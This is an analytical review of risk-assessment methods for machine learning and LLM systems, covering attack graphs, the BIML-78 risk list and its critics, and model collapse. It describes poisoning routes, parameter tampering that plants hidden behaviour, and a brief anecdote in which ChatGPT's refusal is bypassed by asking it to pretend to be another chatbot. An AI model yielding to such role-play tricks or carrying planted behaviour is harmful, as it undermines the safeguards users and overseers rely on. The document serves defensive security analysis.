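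All three count as medium risks. If a second analyst had rated the damage from tampering with the data at 5 instead of 7, the first two threats would have tied. Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD is subjective and can give inconsistent results, and they use it only for a quick first assessment. The solar case shows that the method can find a flaw, but Mauri and Damiani did the analysis themselves, so it doesn't show whether other analysts would agree.

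A newer method, also called *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), adapts STRIDE's six threats to generative systems and calculates risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. In the paper's only case study, new defences cut the success rate of attacks on a chatbot from 80% to 15%, but the risk score only halved, from 20 to 10. The score is therefore too rough to measure how much safer the chatbot became. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scoring relies heavily on the analyst's judgement.

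### Attack graphs

An attack graph is a map of the ways an attacker could combine weaknesses to reach a goal. Its nodes stand for facts about the system, such as "the web server can connect to the database", and for things the attacker could gain, such as control of a machine. A step may require several conditions at once, and an attacker may have several routes to the same gain. The program MulVAL generates these graphs automatically from network scans, public vulnerability databases and a set of rules.

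MulVAL treats a file of training data like any other file, but someone who can alter it can also change the decisions of a model on a different machine. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds rules for machine learning to MulVAL. Under one rule, an attacker can poison a regularly retrained model if they can write to its training data and labels, have similar data to practise on, know the model's task and can query the model.

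They also built a severity score for each kind of attack. Eight experts compared attributes in pairs, answering questions such as which of two kinds of access is harder to get. The experts agreed well, with a score of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement. They ranked poisoning fairly low because it requires write access to the training set. That ranking makes sense for a bank's private database, but anyone who can post a comment on a public web page may be able to write to a language model's training data. The graph handles this better than a fixed severity score because it treats write access as a fact about the particular system.

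To calculate risk, Bitton and colleagues give each ordinary vulnerability a probability of 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35, depending on how hard it is to exploit. They give attacks on models the same three probabilities, depending on how well each attack performs. They multiply the probabilities along a route and then multiply the result by an impact value.

Their demonstration uses an invented company network. On the first route, an attacker queries the public prediction service and crafts an input that fools the model. This gives 0.61 × 0.33, or about 0.20. On the second, the attacker breaks into the web server, uses it to break into the database of training data, and poisons the model:

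$$0.71\times 0.61\times 0.35\times 0.66\approx 0.10$$

They conclude that the company should block the first route first, although poisoning would do more harm.

This result depends on the probability assigned to the poisoning attack. The demonstration uses 0.35 because the attack's performance is low, but the paper's own formula assigns 0.71 to low performance. With 0.71, the second route comes to about 0.20, the same as the first. The formula is probably wrong, since an attack that performs badly should be less likely to succeed. But a company that programmed the formula as printed would get the wrong priorities.

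### A small graph for the lender

Suppose an attacker wants to alter the lender's store of training data. One route is to break into the public web server, with a probability of 0.3, and from there into the store, with a probability of 0.5. The other is to trick a data engineer into revealing a password, with a probability of 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.) The first route works with a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

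$$1-(1-0.15)(1-0.10)=0.235$$

The steps and routes are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who is good at one kind of break-in is often good at others. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled, with a 0.5 chance of success at the first step, 0.8 at the second and 0.18 with the password. For the other half, the chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.02. The averages are still 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, but the combined chance rises to 0.27. Shared weaknesses also raise it. If the web server and the store have the same administrator password, an attacker who learns it at the first step has already completed the second.

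An analyst can avoid part of this problem by estimating how likely the second step is once the first has succeeded. Bitton and colleagues can't do this because they take each probability from a rating of one vulnerability in isolation.

The guesses affect the result here even more than the independence assumption does. If the chance of breaking into the web server is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, the combined chance is anywhere from 0.145 to 0.37. A rating of how hard a flaw is to exploit also doesn't measure how many people will try, so even an accurate 0.235 wouldn't be the lender's chance of an incident this year.

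The graph can still help the lender choose between two fixes. Security keys for staff would close the password route and leave a risk of 0.15. An extra check between the web server and the store would halve the probability of that step and leave a risk of about 0.17, so the keys look slightly better. But if the probability of breaking into the web server is 0.5, higher than the lender thinks, the keys would leave a risk of 0.25 and the check about 0.21. The check becomes the better choice when that probability exceeds roughly 0.36. The lender only needs a good idea of whether it is above or below that figure, which a week of testing might provide.

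### From a diagram to a sum of money

von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, object that STRIDE-AI requires analysts to match failures to threats by hand. Their seven-step method automates much of this. The user chooses the main asset and security goal and draws the system with a set of labelled symbols. A program called ThreatFinderAI then identifies the assets, looks up possible threats in catalogues from ENISA, MITRE and OWASP, and suggests controls. The user discards the threats that don't apply and can estimate the cost of the risks that remain. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, had already turned a survey of the field into a formal model to guide this sort of analysis.

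von der Assen and colleagues are unusual in having tested their method on other people. Four experts first analysed a platform for sharing clinical data and found 44 threats. Seven participants with no stated knowledge of cybersecurity then analysed the same platform with ThreatFinderAI. By the experts' assessment, four of them found all the relevant threats, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI. However, the program's list of 96 threats already contained everything the experts had found, so the participants had to recognise threats and didn't have to think of them. Nobody did the task without the program for comparison.

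The method's financial estimates come from a separate case, a law firm that wanted a language model to draft letters. For each possible loss, the firm's side estimated a range for the number of events and a range for the cost of each, with 90% or 95% confidence. The program then simulated 100,000 outcomes:

| Possible loss | Events in ten years | Cost of each, in Swiss francs | Pessimistic total |
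|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection fines | 0 to 2 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 233,629 |
| Lost customers | 0 to 5 | 100,000 to 500,000 | 2,667,088 |
| Legal disputes | 0 to 1 | 200,000 to 300,000 | 582,141 |

About a fifth of the simulated outcomes were worse than the pessimistic total. Yet in every row that total is higher than the largest number of events multiplied by the largest cost (for instance, two fines of 100,000 francs, or 200,000). If the estimators were 90% confident in their ranges, outcomes this bad should have been much rarer. Von der Assen and colleagues don't comment on this. They also call the results annualised, although the estimates cover ten years, so a manager who took them literally could overstate the yearly loss by a factor of ten.

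The ranking of the three risks is more reliable than the estimated amounts. Lost customers could cost far more than the other two, but this was already obvious from the ranges used in the simulation. The more useful results for the firm were design changes, such as automatically removing personal details from prompts. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such estimates correct while there is so little data on AI risks.

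### Measuring some of the inputs

In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for security throughout a model's life and apply it to a program that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. They divided the system into 16 elements, such as data stores and connections between processes, and rated the likelihood and impact of all six STRIDE threats for each. Unlike BIML's analysis, this covers the connections between components as well as the components themselves. Only six of the 96 likelihood ratings were high.

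They then attacked the program with poisoned training data and adversarial examples, with and without a set of defences. One type of adversarial example raised the program's miss rate from 9.9% to 35.6% without the defences, and from 11.4% to 14.9% with them. The defences therefore made the program slightly worse when it was not under attack, and they also increased the time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds.

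With these figures, an engineer can work out how common attacks would have to be for the defences to pay off. If the miss rates behave like simple averages, which is only roughly true, the defended program misses fewer pedestrians overall when more than about 7% of images are under this attack:

$$\frac{11.4-9.9}{(35.6-9.9)-(14.9-11.4)}\approx 0.07$$

In practice the share would presumably be far lower, but an attacker could concentrate on one crossing, where every missed pedestrian matters. The experiment measures the harm from an attack and the harm the defences cause. Analysts still have to judge how likely an attack is and how to weigh a rare, deliberate harm against a small, everyday one.

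The tests provide good evidence about the defences but little about the ratings. Zhang and colleagues attacked the program in ways they had already identified as serious. They didn't test the threats they had rated low, where a mistaken rating would do the most damage. They also left out denial of service, although they had rated it high for two elements.

### When is it worth calculating?

None of these groups compared its scores with later incidents, so there is no evidence that the scores predict incidents better than an experienced reviewer's ratings of high, medium or low. A proper test would require scoring many systems, following them for several years and checking whether those with high scores had more incidents. That would be slow, and companies would have to report incidents they might prefer to hide.

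The better argument for using numbers is that other people can check them, whereas they can't check BIML's unexplained ranking. With simple arithmetic, a reader can find the problem with the law firm's losses and the conflict over the value of 0.35. Numbers can also narrow a disagreement. Two managers who disagree about the lender's fixes may find they differ only about the web server.

These methods take time, though, and can make guesses look like measurements. An organisation with ten assets that used the HP Labs framework in full would need 310 ratings just to link the factors to the assets. The law firm's estimated median loss from lost customers, 1,822,151 francs, looks like a total from its accounts. McGraw's preference for three broad levels is reasonable when one risk is plainly worse than the others, or when a fix is so cheap that its exact priority doesn't matter. Calculation is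 more useful when an organisation must choose which expensive fixes to fund from one budget and their value depends on how several steps combine. Even then, the lender should work with ranges and check whether its decision changes within them.

Attack graphs also cover only the risks on BIML's list that involve an attacker. The lender can often measure the other risks directly, without an expert's estimate, for instance by comparing predicted and actual defaults in different postcodes.

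## Criticism and evidence from practice

In February 2020, a month after BIML released its report, Adam Shostack reviewed it on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He welcomed it as an important step towards a systematic analysis of machine learning systems, but thought many of the risks would be hard to work with. Most of his complaints concern particular entries, so readers can check them against the report.

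### Do the risks overlap?

Shostack couldn't tell which problems belonged under `[raw:1:data confidentiality]` and which under `[raw:3:storage]`, two of the raw data risks, because insecure storage is an obvious way to lose confidentiality. The entries mostly answer this, since they describe separate risks despite their misleading names. The confidentiality entry is about secrets that leak out of a trained model during normal use, while the storage entry is about who can get at the stored data. If an intruder copies the lender's loan records from a server, that is a storage problem, and the lender would deal with it by restricting access to the server. It would be a confidentiality problem if somebody worked out from the scoring service that a neighbour once had a loan, and the lender would then need to limit what the service reveals.

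The storage entry overlaps more seriously with `[raw:2:trustworthiness]`. Its second half covers attackers who influence data before anyone stores it, and it ends with advice that engineers consider what happens when an attacker controls their sources. The trustworthiness entry covers how an attacker might tamper with raw data, so a team that takes the entries in order will have much the same discussion twice. The team will then reach `[data:4:storage]`, which repeats a question from the earlier storage entry word for word and adds only a pointer to insider attacks. `[eval:7:data problems]` contains only the remark that attacks on data make training and evaluation difficult, which already follows from the entry on poisoning.

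Some repetition is useful, because different people may look after the raw data and the finished datasets. Shostack didn't object to a risk that applies in several places. He also saw a trade-off in BIML's decision to analyse components and not the data flows between them. Including the flows would have made the risks easier to tell apart but the list even more repetitive, because risks such as tampering would have appeared for many of the flows.

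### Mixed entries and odd names

Shostack also noticed that the entries differ in kind. He described text encoding as something an attacker could do, storage as something that could go wrong, and legal trouble as an effect of things going wrong. He was right about the mixture, though one of his examples is debatable. `[raw:7:text encoding]` is about whether a system that expects plain ASCII text will fail gracefully when it receives Unicode, and it does not mention an attacker. The Unicode could come from a supplier's software update or from somebody sending strange characters on purpose, so this entry would not fit a single category even if the list were sorted into attacks, faults and effects.

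The list mixes faults, attacks and effects, which makes it harder to assign work. An engineer can test for a fault or defend against an attack, but can't do much about an effect, such as a legal claim, without first finding its cause. Other entries are too broad to assign to anyone. For example, `[raw:13:utility]` is the risk that a poor choice of data or model can lead to wrong conclusions, which covers a large part of the list.

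Shostack found "trustworthiness" an odd label for tampering with input data. The label is defensible because the entry also covers sources that drift or disappear without tampering. His complaint about "encoding integrity" is stronger. That label covers unrepresentative samples in the raw data risks, damage during processing in the dataset assembly risks, and misleading metadata in the top ten, so if one team recorded that it had checked encoding integrity, the next team wouldn't know which of these had been checked.

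### An analysis or a tool?

Shostack's broadest criticism was that BIML didn't explain when or how to use its lists. A team can remember STRIDE's six categories and apply them in a meeting, but 78 risks seemed to him more like a library. He asked whether BIML expected senior engineers to discuss them all in a series of meetings. He also suggested a deck of cards, since the threat-modelling game Elevation of Privilege also has 78 threat cards.

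McGraw and colleagues give one brief instruction, which is to map a system onto the nine components and consider the risks for each. They call this "a straightforward exercise that should yield fruit", but don't explain who should take part, what to write down or when to stop. They also call the list of risks "somewhat dauntingly large". If four people spent ten minutes together on each risk, they would need 13 hours of meetings, or 52 person-hours.

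Shostack concluded that the report is better seen as an analysis than as a tool for analysis, although someone could build a tool around its core. McGraw and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since they offer "a generic baseline and a set of risks to consider". But they also expected the list to be useful to people less experienced than themselves, and the missing instructions matter for those readers.

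Shostack asked for an explanation of how the top ten related to the long list, then apologised when he saw that each top-ten entry ends with the labels of the risks it draws on. If an experienced reviewer could miss those labels, other readers probably will too. Shostack also asked for the lists to have names, and his own name for the long one, the BIML-78, remained in use.

### Designing and fielding real systems

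Chen and Babar (2022), in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, reviewed 141 papers on attacks and secure development. They accept that BIML's work can serve as a framework for risk analysis but object, without giving an example, that it "lacks an in-depth consideration to design, implement and field" machine learning-based systems. On design, they are partly objecting that BIML wrote a baseline and left the rest to others, which BIML had said it would do.

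The point about fielding has more substance. Chen and Babar divide a system's life into problem definition, data management, model construction, deployment and maintenance. BIML has no component for problem definition, the stage when a team decides what the system must do and must never do. Chen and Babar describe one project in which researchers used the safety requirements for detecting pedestrians at crossings to work out what the training data had to contain.

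BIML has no component for maintenance either. A model can become less accurate after release, and its owner may not notice because nobody has labelled the recent data. The lender has this problem, since a loan it grants today may not default for years. Chen and Babar mention two research tools for monitoring models in use. MLDEMON estimates performance when labels are scarce, and SelfChecker raises an alarm when it detects inconsistencies inside a neural network.

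The inventory that Bitton and colleagues compiled for their attack graphs includes other parts missing from BIML's nine components. They distinguish a research pipeline, in which a data scientist works by hand on one computer with fixed data, from a production pipeline, which runs on many computers and retrains its models automatically. Using Uber's and Google's platforms as references, they list 15 parts of a production system. BIML's list is closer to the research pipeline. It includes no repository where a company keeps its models with their settings and test results, and no trial in which a new model handles a small share of live requests before replacing the old one. An attacker who can edit the repository might put an old, flawed model back into service without touching the training data or learning algorithm.

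### What students missed with a list in front of them

The available experiments on how well people use a list of threats concern STRIDE, not BIML. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students in computer science over three years. Working in teams, the students diagrammed the flow of data through a digital publishing system and matched each item in the diagram to the STRIDE categories. They then looked for specific threats using 12 "threat trees", or branching checklists.

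The researchers measured precision, the share of reported threats that were correct, and recall, the share of applicable threats that a team found:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{incorrect}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct}+\text{overlooked}}$$

One team reported 18 correct threats and three incorrect ones, and missed 44, so its precision was 86% (18/21) and its recall was 29% (18/62). The ten teams in the first two years averaged 81% precision and 36% recall. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls, and averaged 76% precision and 31% recall.

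The low recall is worse than it looks, because the experts who marked the reports counted a threat as overlooked only if it applied to the system and was in the catalogue the students had been told to use. The students missed nearly two thirds of these threats. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that the number of threats overwhelmed the students. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

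Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and overlooked two, while another found eight and overlooked 52. The team that found 53 also reported the most incorrect threats, 15. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more correct threats. In the first two years, teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

If a team used the BIML-78 as badly as the study's participants used STRIDE, and all 78 risks applied to its system, it would overlook about 50 of them. That may be too pessimistic, because a flat list is probably easier to work through than a dozen branching trees, and the participants were students with no practical experience of STRIDE. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that people will consider a risk just because it is listed.

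All the teams used STRIDE, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Results from the third year hint that they would have. That year, the students wrote security requirements both before and after the analysis. They first assumed that users would log in somehow, but afterwards they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, protected connections and sessions that expire. However, they had also spent more time on the system by then, and there were only four teams.

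### Boxes or connections?

BIML attaches risks to components, which raises the question of whether it matters how a team goes through a diagram. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an earlier comparison by having 45 master's students analyse a home monitoring system. Some teams applied STRIDE to each element of the diagram and others to each interaction between elements. The element-by-element version treats data flows as elements too, so the experiment doesn't quite test components against data flows.

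Mbaka and Tuma found no significant difference between the two STRIDE variants in precision or correct threats per hour. They couldn't show that the variants were equivalent either, so there may be a difference that the experiment was too small to detect. The teams that worked by interaction did slightly better, even though STRIDE's documentation describes that variant as more suitable for experts. The original experiment had found a significant difference in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma didn't measure in their replication. Low recall was the students' main weakness in the Belgian study by Scandariato and colleagues.

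One experiment rarely settles such questions. Mbaka and Tuma describe another comparison, in which a visual method of risk assessment at first seemed better than a textual one for identifying threats, but the two performed equally well when researchers repeated the experiment. Mbaka and Tuma also looked at 15 replications in software engineering and found that 73% used only academic participants. There is less evidence about professionals. In interviews that Mbaka and Tuma cite, people in agile software organisations valued STRIDE despite the work involved, but said their developers lacked the expertise for it.

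### Has anyone tested the BIML-78?

Shostack suspected that BIML's report would work best for people who already specialise in machine learning security, and noted that this could be tested. There is no known outside trial of the BIML-78, although companies seldom publish their design reviews. The only documented application is BIML's own 2024 analysis of large language models, which can show that the list is adaptable but not that other people can use it. Chen and Babar reproduce the top ten and use it to classify published attacks rather than applying it to a system.

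The trial of ThreatFinderAI by von der Assen and colleagues comes closest to a test. Their program does roughly what Shostack had suggested for BIML by turning a library of threats into a tool, but it draws on other catalogues. It also shortens the list of threats before the user reads it. For a law firm that wanted to draft letters with a language model, the program identified ten assets on the diagram and displayed the four that mattered for confidentiality. It suggested six threats to the customer data. The firm wasn't training a model on that data, so a filter removed the threats that arise during development and left three.

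BIML's list would be harder to shorten this way. If a system does not keep learning during use, build on somebody else's model or rely on sensors, a team can drop about ten of the 78 risks but still has nearly 70 to discuss. Filtering by what the system has to protect would remove more, but BIML doesn't label risks by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Von der Assen and colleagues also asked their seven participants to rate the program on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. The scores ranged from 45 to 85, and the three participants who didn't find all the relevant threats gave the three lowest. With so few people, this may be a coincidence, or those who struggled with the task may have blamed the program. But the pattern fits Shostack's view that usability deserves testing.

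A useful trial of the BIML-78 would give several teams the same system design and show the list to only half of them. Independent experts would first have to write down the risks they considered important, including any that BIML omits, because otherwise the trial would mainly measure how thoroughly teams read the list.

### What practitioners have to work with

In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues published interviews with 28 organisations and concluded that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their machine learning systems. Bitton and colleagues made the same point a year later, arguing that existing risk assessment tools did not cover attacks on models and that the software libraries for testing models did not cover the systems around them. By this account, practitioners needed a way to connect the two, which a longer list of risks would not provide.

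For *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges* (2021), Serban and Visser interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 48 software architects about systems with machine learning components. Privacy played only a marginal role in their design decisions compared with traditional concerns such as scalability. The interviewees also considered many published solutions to their design problems incomplete. These findings are about architecture in general and the survey was small, but they suggest that it would be hard to persuade design teams to spend 52 hours discussing security.

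More recent evidence comes from *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a small user study. None of the ten participants with less than ten years' experience in cybersecurity considered it irrelevant to machine learning. Some participants learned about attacks from the mainstream news. Asked how to protect data, participants mentioned specialised techniques such as federated learning, but also encryption, multi-factor authentication and hiring an expert. A list like BIML's could help such people ask an expert better questions, even if they couldn't do the analysis themselves.

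### Where do attacks strike?

BIML's decision to leave out most infrastructure is hard to judge because nobody knows how often real attacks target models, data, or the ordinary software and hardware underneath. Research papers are a poor guide because they reflect what researchers like to study. Of the 52 papers on attacks that Chen and Babar reviewed, 30 concerned models, 15 data and only seven the surrounding system. Stealing an administrator's password may be a more common way into a machine learning system, but the method isn't new enough to be the subject of a research paper.

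*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) reports a search for threats missing from MITRE ATLAS, covering 14 research papers, cases from the AI Incident Database, and GitHub discussions of machine learning projects. The researchers also collected CVE identifiers from the GitHub discussions and traced the vulnerabilities to the software dependencies responsible.

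These sources are useful for finding threats but can't show how common each kind is. CVE identifiers are mostly assigned to software products and rarely to trained models, so counting them makes infrastructure look like the main problem regardless of what attackers do. An incident database contains only what people notice and choose to report. A stolen server may be obvious within hours, while a poisoned model may keep working well enough that nobody investigates. Adding up cases from all three sources would combine their biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

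### Was BIML right to set infrastructure aside?

The lack of reliable figures means that the case has to rest on how attacks work. Other guidance covers passwords and software updates, but some attacks on infrastructure have effects that a general security checklist wouldn't lead anyone to look for. Chen and Babar describe several:

- Researchers used a memory flaw in an outside software library to make an image classifier give wrong answers of their choosing.
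- A malicious supplier of training code can make a model memorise its user's private data. The model remains accurate, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.
- An attacker with access to a running program's memory can plant hidden behaviour by overwriting a small number of the model's parameters.
- Someone with physical access to a computer can reconstruct a whole neural network from the unencrypted traffic to its graphics processor.

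A conventional security reviewer might find the memory flaw in the library and recommend an update, but probably wouldn't check whether an attacker had already used it to change the model's answers. A reviewer who followed BIML's list would examine the model and its data, but might assume the library was sound. Competent reviewers using either approach could therefore miss the connection between the library flaw and the model's changed answers.

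BIML's exclusion therefore went too far, but the remedy is fairly simple. For each of the nine components, the team can ask what software and hardware it runs on, and what somebody who controlled them could make the system do or reveal. For the lender, the answers might include changing the cut-off for loans, copying the model or approving a particular applicant. The team can then use standard guidance to help protect the machines, and its own answers to decide what to check if that protection fails.

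## Applying the method to large language models

On 24 January 2024 BIML published a second ARA, of large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. Few companies can afford to build one from scratch. Most build an application on a foundation model, a large pre-trained model that somebody else made. BIML wanted to show that engineers could adapt the BIML-78 to a more specific kind of system, and to give them a detailed list of risks for it. The new list has 81 risks, 23 of which lie inside the foundation model, where its maker decides how to handle them.

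### Four components in a black box

BIML kept the nine components from 2020 but put four of them in a black box: dataset assembly, datasets, the learning algorithm and evaluation. Raw data, inputs, the model, the inference algorithm and outputs stayed outside it. McGraw told Decipher, a security news site, that the team was surprised by how much of the diagram the vendor now controlled.

The new diagram makes the customer's position look slightly better than it is. Raw data are outside the box because anyone can read the web, but customers don't know which parts of it the maker collected. The model is also outside, even though customers who rent access to it never see its parameters.

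The four hidden components account for 33 of the 78 risks in the 2020 list, including poisoning, overfitting and training that can't be reproduced. An engineer who trains a small model can work on all of these risks, but one who rents a large model has to accept whatever its maker did about them.

Training also has more stages than the 2020 diagram suggests. In *Interview with Gary McGraw* (McGraw and Farrow, 2024), McGraw explains that a model first learns word patterns from a very large amount of unlabelled text. People then fine-tune it by showing it what good answers look like. Finally, the maker writes instructions that steer the model's behaviour without changing its parameters. A reviewer would want to know what text the maker used, who judged the answers and what the instructions are, but may not be able to find out any of this.

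### What moved up the list

The top risk in 2020 was adversarial examples. In 2024 it was recursive pollution, in which the output of language models ends up in the training data of later ones. McGraw went through six of the new top ten with Farrow, and all six have at least a rough counterpart in the 2020 list:

| Top-ten risk in 2024 | Closest entry in 2020 | Place in the 2020 top ten |
|---|---|---|
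| Recursive pollution | Looping | None |
| Data debt | Data trustworthiness | 6 |
| Improper use | Improper re-use of a model | 4, under transfer attacks |
| Prompt manipulation | Adversarial examples | 1 |
| Poison in the data | Data poisoning | 2 |
| Data ownership | Legal problems with raw data | None |

Looping ranked only eighth among the raw data risks in 2020, and McGraw and colleagues illustrated it with a rumour about Google Translate. Data debt is the set of problems a developer accumulates by collecting more text than anyone can check. This risk goes further than the earlier entry on trustworthiness, which assumed that engineers could at least ask whether their sources were suitable.

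Prompt manipulation takes far less skill than the attacks on image classifiers that dominated research in 2020, which required some mathematics to change thousands of pixels in the right direction. Anyone who can write a sentence can try to manipulate a prompt. McGraw describes asking ChatGPT to talk like a pirate. It refused, so he told it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and it complied.

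Data ownership became more pressing because models can reproduce their training data. Farrow recalls a talk in which the researcher Nicholas Carlini extracted almost exact copies of paintings from image generators, and by 2024 authors and companies were suing AI developers over the use of their work. The 2020 list already included copyright, but as one of several legal problems with public data.

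### Reviewing a design that nobody will show you

Suppose the lender wants a foundation model to summarise letters in which applicants explain gaps in their income. The lender's engineers can still do attack resistance analysis, the first part of McGraw's method, by sending the model letters that contain known attacks.

Ambiguity analysis mostly fails. If two analysts are both guessing about the training data, they learn nothing about the design from their disagreement. Even basic facts are hard to establish. BIML's report gave the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 as 1.4 trillion parameters, and McGraw told Farrow that he got such figures by "fishing around a lot", since OpenAI no longer published them. McGraw also used the same number for the amount of training data. He told Decipher that current models had 1.7 trillion connections and learned from 14 trillion examples.

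That leaves weakness analysis, which was designed for dependencies that the analyst doesn't control. The lender's engineers can write down what they are assuming about the model and ask what would happen if each assumption were false:

- The training text contained no hidden trigger that an applicant could put in a letter.
- The maker won't replace the model with a different version without warning.
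- Applicants' letters won't become training data for the next model.

The lender can use the answers to design its own system. It can show each summary beside the original letter, block the model's access to other customers' records, and never decide an application on a summary alone. These measures limit the damage from a bad model, but they don't help the lender choose a good one. jmason.ie's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024) quotes BIML's complaint that customers had "no useful metrics" for comparing foundation models.

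McGraw told TechTarget, in *Security, bias risks inherent in GenAI black box models*, that training a foundation model further on a company's own data does not remove the risks already in it, whether the model is open or closed, small or large. If the lender can download a model, it can keep using the version it tested, but nobody can read a list of the model's training documents from its parameters.

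A few projects release their data and tools as well as their finished models. *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024) praises OLMo for doing so. A reviewer could examine all nine components of such a system, although there would still be too much text for anyone to read in full.

McGraw also argued that researchers couldn't properly test ideas about training data, because comparing two datasets meant building two models at over $100 million each. That is true of the largest models, but Souly and colleagues learned a lot about poisoning from 72 smaller ones.

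### Recursive pollution and model collapse

BIML's warning about recursive pollution combines two problems. First, false statements spread when a chatbot invents a fact, somebody puts it on a website, and the next model learns it. McGraw compares this to the howl of a guitar held too close to its amplifier. Second, uncommon material disappears, even if every statement is true. McGraw told Decipher that repeated training cuts off the tails of a bell curve, which in medicine include the subtle questions that experts argue about.

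A small example shows how the tails disappear. Suppose that one article in a collection of 1,000 describes a rare treatment. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 new articles, each with a one in 1,000 chance of describing the treatment. The chance that none of them does is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

If none of the new articles mention the treatment and the next model learns only from them, the treatment is lost permanently. If some do mention it, it could still vanish in the next round. The chance that it has vanished after ten rounds is about 84%. A treatment that half the articles mention does not face this risk, so the collection becomes steadily more uniform.

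Researchers call this decline model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, demonstrated it with a small language model of 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new dataset, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity (where lower is better) went from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. (One of the co-authors was Papernot, whose paper on design principles BIML had criticised in 2020.)

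A collapsed model may still work, but its answers gradually drift, according to the Science News article *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*. Collapse also depends heavily on what happens to the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original text in every generation, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

The web normally gains generated text without losing all the old text, and this makes a large difference. Suppose a model learns an average from 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate will typically be off by 0.1. It then generates 100 new measurements around that estimate, with the same standard deviation, for the next model to learn from.

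If each model learns only from the latest 100 measurements, every generation adds a new random error of the same size. The variance of the estimate after *t* generations is *t*/100, so the typical error grows from 0.1 after one generation to 1 after 100.

If each model instead learns from everything so far, the latest batch is only one part of a growing pile. In generation *i* it makes up 1/*i* of the data, so its random error counts for much less. The variance is now

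$$\frac{1}{100}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{600}\approx 0.016$$

The typical error therefore never exceeds 0.13, no matter how many generations follow. The original measurements become a tiny share of the accumulated data but still keep the estimate close to the truth.

This calculation covers only random errors, which tend to cancel out. If many models produce the same false claim, adding more of their output won't remove it. McGraw, Geer and Figueroa consider only collections from 2021 or earlier to be free of pollution, and those can't help with newer subjects. Nobody wrote about a drug approved in 2026 before chatbots were common, so training data about it may mix generated articles with human ones from the beginning.

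Developers also choose much of the generated text they train on. *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that such data are cheaper than hiring people and carry less risk of copyright or privacy problems, and that some of the best models depend on them. In the experiment with Wikipedia articles, nobody discarded bad output. If developers keep only programs that pass their tests, for instance, the tests add information the model didn't have, and the next model can improve.

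BIML was right to treat recursive pollution as a design problem, since it needs no attacker and the damage comes from how the parts connect. But its ranking as the top risk seems too high. The best evidence for model collapse comes from experiments that throw away the original data, which a developer has little reason to do. BIML ranked "poison in the data" lower, even though a few hundred planted documents can compromise a model whose developer keeps the original data.

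### A list of ingredients

BIML's main remedy for the black box is regulation. In a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), BIML asks governments to regulate foundation models before regulating their use by other companies. In its report, BIML calls it "folly" to control the use of these models without controlling their design, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024).

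The rules McGraw wanted were mostly about disclosure. He compared a foundation model to a can of food whose label should list the ingredients, so that customers could object if they included the message board 4chan. In Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, he demanded a list of exactly what each vendor took from the internet. This argument follows from the diagram, because customers must rely on the maker to tell them what is in the four hidden components if nobody else can see them, and competition alone hadn't persuaded makers to do so.

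McGraw, Geer and Figueroa also argue for keeping records of training data by analogy with ordinary software. Careful developers keep old source code and the tools used to build it so that they can reconstruct a past version after an attack. A model maker with equally good records of its training data could find out which models had learned from a poisoned website. Customers would benefit even if the maker showed those records only to investigators.

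A public list of a model's training sources has limits. A food label is useful because people know what peanuts do to someone with an allergy, but nobody knows how much 4chan text in the training data is too much. McGraw agreed with Farrow that knowing a model's ingredients wouldn't explain how it works. Attackers could also use a detailed list to choose which websites to poison. A list of websites is far too coarse to identify a particular planted document.

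The European Union now requires something close to what BIML asked for. Under the AI Act, companies that have released a general-purpose model since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training data, while those with older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks for the following:

- the kinds of data, and their amount in very broad bands (for text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words)
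- the names of large public datasets
- the websites that supplied the most material, generally the top 10% of domain names by volume
- whether the company used data from its own customers
- whether it trained on data that it had generated with AI, and with which models

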